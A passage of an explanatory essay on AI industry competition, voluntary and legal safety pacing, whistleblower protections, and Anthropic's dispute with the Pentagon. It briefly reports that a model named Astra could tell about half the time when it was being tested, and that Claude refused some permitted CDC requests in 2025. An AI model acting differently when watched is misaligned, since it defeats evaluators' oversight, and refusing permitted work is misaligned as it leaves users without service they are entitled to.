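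Thanassoulis (2022) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion with a different model. Markets with many small firms resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional reaction. An AI start-up could specialise in carefully tested models for hospitals, for example. But few people would react as strongly to a falsified test result as to child labour.

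These are theoretical models, and frontier AI differs from both. A few large developers compete for a technical lead that may be very valuable even when many companies want it. Dewatripont and Tirole also find that intense competition may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and nonprofits. That matters for AI because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit.

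### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI development. In the letter, which the blogger thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

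OpenAI's safety framework sets out which safeguards a model needs. Since 2025, it has allowed the company to relax those requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, as the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy also allowed weaker safeguards if another developer had reached the same level of danger without equivalent protection.

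The argument for such clauses is reasonable. If criminals can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, another company protects few people by refusing to provide them. But if every company has a clause like this, a lapse by the least careful one can lead all the others to loosen their safeguards. Each company also decides for itself whether a rival's system is dangerous enough to trigger the clause, and the company would profit from deciding that it is.

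These clauses also create a problem for whistleblowers and rival firms. Revealing that a company released a dangerous model without safeguards may give that company's competitors grounds to weaken their own. If the authorities quickly force the company to withdraw the model, the competitors lose that excuse.

80,000 Hours gives a recent example of the pressure to release. After OpenAI found that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, it paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. The pause shows that companies sometimes hold back on their own, though the release suggests that this restraint can be limited.

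### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. He argued that six weeks was "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

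The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effects of this delay and two other measures in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
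| 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to build better ones | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. On these figures, a six-week delay gives the world only about two to three extra days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect, and all these numbers depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

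It is also hard to tell how much restraint hurts a company. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading 11 days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that investors do not punish caution. A major stock index added Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, so investors already knew about it. According to the same post, Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost much of its lead by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June.

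Tech Trenches also objects that people outside Anthropic cannot check the delay because they did not see the original start date and will not see the new one. A reader of StanislavKrym's post raised the same doubt. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, "someone would whistleblow".

That is plausible, partly because Anthropic has made statements to investors about the delay. An employee with evidence that those statements were false could report a possible securities violation to the SEC, and might receive a reward. If Anthropic had made the promise only in a blog post and had no outside investors, the employee would have far less protection. A legislature that relies on voluntary pledges could close this gap by making it an offence to misstate publicly whether a company is keeping its pledges.

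### Common rules

Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and the waiting period. He had argued in September that regulation works best because it also covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. In the example of the two firms, this corresponds to imposing the same release date on both.

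One objection to American rules is that they would not bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies released each new model later, Chinese companies would also learn from it later, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

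Lifland is less optimistic. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. If he is right, a national rule would solve the problem of competition between American companies but not between countries.

Common rules may also favour the companies that already lead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would burden new companies more than rich, established ones. Lawmakers could exempt most start-ups by applying the rules only above a certain level of computing power or capability, but this would not help a start-up that was catching up with the leaders. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. He agrees with Amodei that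 commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and concludes that the industry should not be left to regulate itself.

A rule also has to be harder to game than a voluntary promise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic could not game. He complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another for its real decisions. A waiting period is easier to enforce than a duty to assess risks well, because an employee or an embedded evaluator can see whether a company used a model too early.

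### Liability and buyers

If companies had to pay for the harm they caused, they would have a reason to test even without a specific rule. Suppose a company gains $30 million by skipping a test, but skipping it adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, far more than the gain. But if victims can prove the cause in only one case in five, the expected payment falls to $20 million, and skipping is profitable again. A company also cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. Amodei argues that AI companies need both regulation and liability, and that complying with the regulations should not excuse a company from paying for harm.

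Buyers could also reward care. In the example, they would have to move enough business away from a company that skips precautions to cut its profit from $140 million to under $110 million. They would need to know which company had skipped them, and a whistleblower could help with that too. They would also need to care. A bank that buys an AI model has good reason to worry about leaks of its own data, but much less reason to worry that the model helps a stranger make explosives. Some buyers want fewer limits, and the Pentagon changed its AI suppliers after Anthropic insisted on some.

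Competition for staff may work better. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim, and thezvi notes that applicants may praise whatever they think will get them hired. Still, the mechanism is believable, since AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, and researchers know more than customers about which practices matter. But it depends on practices that job applicants can see, so a company would gain no advantage in hiring from running an internal test honestly unless former employees were free to talk about it.

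### The cost of having no rival

A single dominant company might seem to solve the problem of racing. In the example, a company that owned the whole market would save $20 million by skipping the test but would bear both companies' accident losses, $60 million in all, so it would test. Becker and Milbourn's results also suggest that two credit rating agencies produced more informative ratings than three.

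But the company would test only if it judged the accident risk correctly, and nobody outside it would have the experience to tell when it was wrong. Its employees would also have less reason to speak up. The hypothetical engineer who knew about a falsified safety test would report it only if a rival both corroborated the report and offered a job, so with no rival the engineer would keep quiet. A dominant company could also grow careless for reasons the table leaves out, such as managers wanting a bonus this year.

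So competition makes misconduct both more tempting and easier to detect. The example gives a rough way to weigh the two effects. With no fine, the second company only adds pressure to skip the test. With a fine of $100 million, the outcome depends on whether the second company and its contacts with employees raise the chance of detection above 30%. If they do, both companies test, and the public keeps the benefit of a second set of experts. Brin's case for regulated competition also depends on the rules catching enough cheats.

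### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Companies could also agree to be careful. In the example, if both promised to test, each one's earnings would rise from $40 million to $80 million. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. In his September essay, Amodei asked for a waiver to let frontier AI companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations within hours, according to Miller (2026), *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

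The law firm Holland & Knight's analysis *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement between companies as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, in violation of the Sherman Act of 1890. Existing exceptions protect companies only partly. For example, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets registered joint research ventures avoid triple damages, but it does not make every agreement between them legal.

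Companies may not be able to defend the agreement by arguing that it makes people safer. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, saying that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the society could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. An agreement to run a particular test is easier to defend than one to release models more slowly, because companies can still compete on everything else. The consumers already suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI object to this broader kind of slowdown.

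Judges have reason to be suspicious when rival companies agree to slow down. Executives could describe both an agreement to test models and an agreement to release nothing new for a year as safety measures. But testing costs each company, say, $20 million and gives the public safer products, while the pause saves each company the cost of development and customers go on paying for the old product. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

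The government can avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting the pace itself. Companies that obey a legal waiting period have not made an agreement with each other, and antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together for a law. If Congress did grant an exemption, it could limit it to talks that officials attend, and exclude prices, pay and hiring. It could also require each company to report any breach by another that it learns of, so that companies cooperating on safety would still have to inform on each other.

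## Checks on misuse by the state

Laws that make AI companies test their models, or report each other's breaches, work only if the government enforces them. When the government is the wrongdoer, it classifies the evidence, decides whom to prosecute for leaking, and runs most of the offices that receive reports. It also pays no fine that could fund a whistleblower's reward. If a court makes an agency pay damages, the money comes from taxpayers, and the officials responsible usually pay nothing.

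The False Claims Act does not help, because it punishes fraud against the government rather than abuse by it. A private person who sues under the Act, called a relator, does so in the government's name, so a suit against a federal agency would put the United States on both sides of the case. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that relators cannot sue states under the Act either, though in 2003 it allowed suits against local governments. The Act also rarely covers companies that help officials misuse their power. For example, a phone company that gives the NSA the records it requested may have wronged its customers, but it has not defrauded the government.

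Under the reporting rule given earlier, an employee who cannot hope for a reward has only conscience to weigh against the losses, which can now include prison.

The state has no commercial rival that could confirm a whistleblower's report or hire the whistleblower. Opposition politicians are the closest equivalent, since they gain when a scandal hurts the government, and campaigning groups can take officials to court. But campaigning groups cannot lawfully see classified documents, and most members of Congress see few of them.

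### The Whistleblower Protection Act

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civilian employees of the executive branch. It protects reports of what an employee reasonably believes to be a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of money, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Because an official can abuse a power that the law grants, these employees do not always have to point to a violation of law, whereas most private employees in California do.

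Federal employees may also go to the press, unless a statute or a classification order requires secrecy. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was about to take marshals off overnight flights to save money, shortly after a warning about hijackings. Members of Congress protested and the government dropped the plan. It dismissed MacLean in 2006 after learning that he was the source, because a regulation had made the information secret. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the Whistleblower Protection Act still protected him, since only a statute or a presidential order could remove that protection.

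Before going to court, an employee who suffers retaliation must normally complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates the treatment of federal employees. If the office has not acted within 120 days, the employee can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member tribunal, and then to a federal appeals court. The president appoints the special counsel and the board's members.

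### Intelligence staff and contractors

The 1989 Act excludes the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies, and the FBI has its own procedure. A separate 1998 law lets an intelligence employee or contractor take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, the official who audits and investigates an agency from inside. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

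The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not ban retaliation. President Obama added a ban by directive in 2012, Congress made it law for employees in 2014, and contractors gained similar protection only in 2018. Enforcement remains largely inside the executive branch. An agency can also end someone's career by withdrawing their security clearance, and courts have mostly refused to review these decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling.

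A complaint filed in August 2019 did not reach Congress within the 21-day timetable. An intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political opponent. The inspector general found the complaint credible and passed it on within 14 days. The acting director of national intelligence then held it back because Justice Department lawyers had advised that a presidential phone call was not an intelligence activity and so could not be an "urgent concern". Congress received the complaint in late September, after the inspector general had told the committees that it existed and the dispute had become public. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and in April 2020 he dismissed the inspector general.

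Employees of contractors outside the intelligence agencies are better protected. Since 2013, federal law has protected them when they report an abuse of authority connected with a government contract, or a substantial and specific danger to the public. An engineer whose AI company sells to a civilian department could therefore be protected for reporting how officials used the model, if the report went to an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other recipients. The law does not protect reports to the press, and it exempts work for intelligence agencies.

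Anyone who gives classified information to a journalist risks prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, which allows up to ten years in prison for each offence. American courts have not let defendants argue that the public benefited from the disclosure. Reality Winner, who sent The Intercept a single NSA report on Russian hacking, received a sentence of five years and three months.

### Edward Snowden's choice

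Snowden worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting company with NSA contracts. In June 2013 journalists began publishing classified documents he had given them. The first story revealed a secret court order that made the phone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records every day. Prosecutors charged him with theft and two offences under the Espionage Act. He has lived in Russia since that summer.

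Edward Snowden's critics say he could lawfully have gone to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees, which can receive classified material. The NSA said it had found only one relevant email from him, which asked its lawyers whether a presidential order could override a statute. The House intelligence committee concluded in a 2016 report, endorsed by members of both parties, that most of what he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and concerned military and intelligence programmes that mattered to the country's enemies.

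Snowden says that he raised his concerns with more than ten colleagues and superiors. His defenders add that the law did not then protect intelligence contractors, and that earlier whistleblowers had fared badly. Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had helped with a government inquiry into waste at the agency, later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, but the case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

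The people Snowden could properly have told about the phone-records programme already knew about it. The secret surveillance court had approved it, and the congressional committees had received briefings. An inspector general would probably have replied that it was lawful. But in March 2013 the director of national intelligence had publicly told the Senate that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans.

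Later events support the defenders on this programme. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, was a Verizon customer, so the published order gave it the proof of surveillance that the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* had lacked. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in the ACLU's case that Congress had never authorised the collection. Congress ended the collection the following month with the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies. A government privacy board had reported in January 2014 that it had found no threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation.

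The critics are right that none of this justifies releasing documents about lawful spying on foreign governments. In 2016 Eric Holder, who was attorney general when the government charged Snowden, said that Snowden had performed a "public service" by starting the debate but had broken the law and should be punished.

Weak official channels encourage leaks, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an analyst knows of serious misuse and values ending it at V dollars. Going to an inspector general costs the analyst $200,000 on average, and going to the press costs $1.6 million, because it may mean prison. The press has an 80% chance of ending the misuse. If the inspector general has only a 5% chance, an official report is worth making only when V exceeds $4 million, and even then a leak has the higher net value. A leak is worth making once V exceeds $2 million, so the analyst either leaks or keeps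 quiet.

If the inspector general's chance rose to 50%, an official report would be worthwhile once V passed $400,000, and a leak would be the better choice only above about $4.7 million. The figures are invented, but the result does not depend much on them. A government that wants to keep its secrets therefore has reason to make its official reporting channels effective.

### Canada's public-interest defence

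Canada's secrecy law offers a possible defence to people in Snowden's position. Intelligence staff and others permanently bound to secrecy can argue that the public interest in a disclosure outweighed the harm. They must have acted to reveal a crime that someone committed while carrying out official duties. They must normally have gone first to the head of the department or the deputy attorney general, then to an independent review body, and have waited a reasonable time for a reply. Courts can excuse these steps if the disclosure was necessary to prevent death or serious injury. They also consider whether the person revealed more than was necessary.

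Snowden would probably have failed this test, because he took far more than the phone-records order and never approached a review body. He would also have had to point to a crime, and even the American judges who ruled against the phone-records programme did not call it a crime. Someone who had exposed only that programme, after two ignored complaints, would have had a better chance.

Canadian courts have barely tested the defence, so it is hard to know how well it would protect a whistleblower. But unlike American law, it rewards people for using official channels and punishes departments that ignore their reports, by making a later leak easier to defend.

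### The watchdog offices since 2025

These channels depend on a few offices whose heads can refuse to drop a case. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Defense and State Departments. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but he gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, reasoning that Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

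In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, whom the law allowed him to remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A judge restored Dellinger to office, but an appeals court let the dismissal take effect, and he dropped his case in March. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, became acting special counsel, which put a serving cabinet member in charge of the office that investigates retaliation against whistleblowers by other members' departments.

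Trump also removed Cathy Harris, a Democratic member of the Merit Systems Protection Board. For about half of 2025, until October, the board had fewer than the two members it needs to decide appeals. Its administrative judges went on hearing cases, but an agency that lost could appeal to the board, which could not rule. An earlier five-year period without enough members, which began in 2017, had left the board with more than 3,500 undecided cases.

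The privacy board that had examined the phone-records programme lost its three Democratic members in the same period. In February 2026 the government issued a rule allowing it to move about 50,000 career officials into a category with weaker protection against dismissal. Officials who were moved would take complaints of retaliation to their own agencies instead of the special counsel.

The administration argues that, under the Constitution, the president answers to voters for the whole executive branch and cannot do so if officials inside it are beyond his control. This is a serious argument about who should run a department, but a much weaker one about how to handle reports about the president or his appointees, because the person under suspicion can remove the investigator.

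In August 2025 Charles Borges sent his complaint about Social Security records to the Office of Special Counsel, then led by an acting head, and to Congress. Five months later the government admitted that DOGE staff had mishandled data. It did so while correcting what it had told a judge in a lawsuit that labour unions and others had brought over DOGE's data access.

The same filing disclosed that a member of the DOGE team had signed an agreement with a political advocacy group that wanted to compare voter rolls with official data and overturn election results in some states. The Social Security Administration referred two team members for possible breaches of the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees. The Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the Act, is itself under the president's control. An outside opponent's lawsuit had revealed more than the official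 channel, though people knew what to look for because of Borges's public complaint.

Congress may soon be a more useful recipient of whistleblowers' disclosures. From January 2027 Democrats will chair the committees in both chambers, and a chair can usually demand documents and testimony from officials. In the previous two years, the members with the strongest motive to expose the administration lacked that power.

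### Anthropic's two conditions

A company that supplies the government can also try to prevent misuse by refusing to take part. The main test of this in AI is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. The terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

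The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law never anticipated. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

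On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei. According to an undisputed account by an Anthropic official, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept and made two conflicting threats if it refused. He would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

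Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including those unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said that the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". In May the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD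 to expand its oversight*). As of September, officials expected to finish moving all classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Two rulings

The Pentagon had used two statutes, which Congress requires companies to challenge in different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
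|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Similar acts, or those that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

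In California, Judge Rita Lin also found Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors unlawful. She pointed out that officials had praised Claude for two years while the same restrictions applied, and had not mentioned a supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public. In its memo, the Pentagon said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, two days after the memo's date, its author wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

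In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied a broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In his view, it was enough that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term and not because of Anthropic's opinions, since it had kept doing business with the company through years of advocacy.

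Both courts relied on the Pentagon's willingness to keep dealing with Anthropic. Katsas took it to show that officials bore no grudge, and Lin took it to show that they did not believe Anthropic was dangerous. Anthropic refused the term and criticised the Pentagon within the same few weeks, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Lin's account more easily explains the president's and Hegseth's posts, which attacked the company's ideology.

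Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, and warned that a contractor would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The National Law Review's lawyers note that, under the majority's reading, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, or send out an update, might also count as a risk.

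Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December, and the designation remains in force.

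### The government's case

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight, within the laws Congress makes. During the dispute, officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they called illegal, or in weapons without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's conditions would have forbidden nothing the Pentagon planned, and would only have given a private company a say in hard cases.

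Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that the company had wanted officials to call it in real time for permission to make an exception, an arrangement under which a commander could hardly work.

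Katsas worried that a defence system might "fail to engage" because Claude had learned to refuse. At the hearing in May he had pointed out that the Pentagon would soon need a newer model, so testing the current one could not resolve this worry (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem.

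The government dropped one of its more alarming claims, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once it was running on military systems. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. These worries are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but weaker reasons to tell a contractor to stop using Claude in work unrelated to defence. The appeals court did not have to consider such work.

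### What a supplier's refusal can do

A company's refusal stops the government only if nobody else will sell it something nearly as good. If five companies could supply a suitable model, and each had an independent 80% chance of refusing a particular use, all five would refuse only about 33% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the companies that remain.

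The Pentagon needed about seven months to move its classified work, so Anthropic's refusal at least imposed a delay and some expense. The dispute also made public that the government wanted AI for "all lawful uses" and that suppliers could refuse, which few outsiders would otherwise have known. It came closest to combining rivals with insiders when employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

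Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. Yet on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale in history, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might not have survived, and would have known the risk before it refused. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

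Anthropic also benefited from being hard to replace. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were seeking access to Mythos, its model for finding security flaws. On 1 December the company made a version available to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud service for government. Some organisations that tried it earlier had reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities in four months, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

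The contract gave Anthropic little way to check how the Pentagon used Claude. Lin found that the company could not see the military's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. If officials had ignored the ban on mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a government employee or contractor, who might have committed a crime by telling the company. A supplier can also train its model to refuse prohibited requests, which does not require an informant. But the appeals court treated that kind of limit as manipulation, so a supplier that uses it now risks a designation.

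An agreement to allow "all lawful uses" is also only as strict as the government's own view of the law. In 2010 the NSA would have told any supplier that its phone-records programme was lawful, and could have cited the secret court's approval. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the programme was unlawful. A supplier whose contract separately banned mass surveillance would have had a reason to object before that ruling, if it had known about the programme.

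A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report security incidents and worrying model behaviour to the Pentagon. These reports would concern the companies' conduct. Congress could restrain the Pentagon itself by writing Anthropic's two conditions into law. The conditions would then bind officials whichever supplier they chose, and a civilian employee who saw a breach could report it as a violation of the law without having to argue that it was an abuse of authority.

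## How regulators come to serve those they regulate

If Congress wrote such limits into law, some agency would have to enforce them, and the companies and officials under its supervision would have good reason to influence it. Most ways of doing this are legal. A company can hire an agency's staff, supply technical knowledge the agency lacks, or help elect the politicians who control its budget. Research on regulatory capture mostly concerns older areas of regulation such as railways, airlines, patents and finance, because few agencies have regulated frontier AI for more than a year or two.

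### Small groups with large stakes

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want subsidies, fixed prices or rules that handicap substitute products, but Stigler thought it most wants the state to keep new competitors out. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

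On this account, industries get their way because each company has far more at stake than each voter. Limits on oil imports were then costing Americans at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 per person. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, but an oil company with millions at stake could easily afford lobbyists. A politician who refused favours to ten industries would make ten determined enemies, and voters would hardly notice the savings.

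Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Limits were stricter where railway journeys were shorter, and looser where many farmers owned lorries or the roads were good. The three factors accounted for half of the variation between states for four-wheel lorries, but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. Texas and Louisiana openly favoured the railways, letting a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

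AI safety rules fit the pattern, since a handful of companies bear the costs while everyone shares the benefits. Yet some of those companies have asked for regulation. A follower of Stigler would suspect that they want rules start-ups could not afford, though a company that feared careless rivals would also ask for regulation.

### Paying an official to stay silent

Stigler wrote little about what happens inside an agency. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, built a model of it with a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency sometimes finds proof, and Congress sets the firm's payment using the agency's report. The agency cannot invent proof, but it can claim to have found nothing. A low-cost firm gains from this, because it can pass itself off as a high-cost one and keep the difference. It is therefore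 willing to pay the agency for silence. Congress can prevent the deal only if

(1 + λ) × R ≥ G

Here R is the extra income the agency receives for reporting the proof, G is the firm's gain from silence, and λ is the waste in passing on a secret favour. Partly because of the legal risk, a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars.

The same reasoning applies to an inspector who discovers that an AI company falsified a safety test. If the inspector's silence is worth $30 million to the company, and the company has to spend $5 to give the inspector a favour worth $1, the reward for reporting has to be at least $6 million. No government pays inspectors that much, so governments have to rely on conscience and the fear of prison. If there were also a 50% chance that a whistleblower at the company would expose the test anyway, the inspector's silence would be worth only $15 million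 to the company, and a reward of $3 million would be enough.

Laffont and Tirole propose that Congress give the firm weaker incentives to cut its costs. This would leave the firm less profit to hide, but customers would pay higher prices. Laffont and Tirole suspect that such precautions matter more than the collusion itself, which they call only the "tip of the iceberg".

Opposing pressure groups do not necessarily balance each other in this model. Environmentalists who want the firm to produce less also gain when Congress is ill-informed, because it then orders a smaller output. The firm's profit therefore rises as the environmentalists become more powerful. This result holds only if Congress cannot close the firm. The model also assumes that Congress serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification.

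### Jobs after office

Laffont and Tirole thought that cash bribes were uncommon and that the hope of a future job was a much more common influence. Officials do take such jobs. Kanter and Carpenter (2023) found in *The Revolving Door In Health Care Regulation* that 15% of the people appointed to the US health department between 2004 and 2020 came straight from private industry and 32% left for it.

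CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes a study of 6,430 directors and executives at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Only 495 of them (7.7%) had come from government, but 298 of the 500 companies had at least one. Of those 495, only 128 had moved into the sector they had worked in as officials. Few or none came from the Federal Trade Commission or the Environmental Protection Agency.

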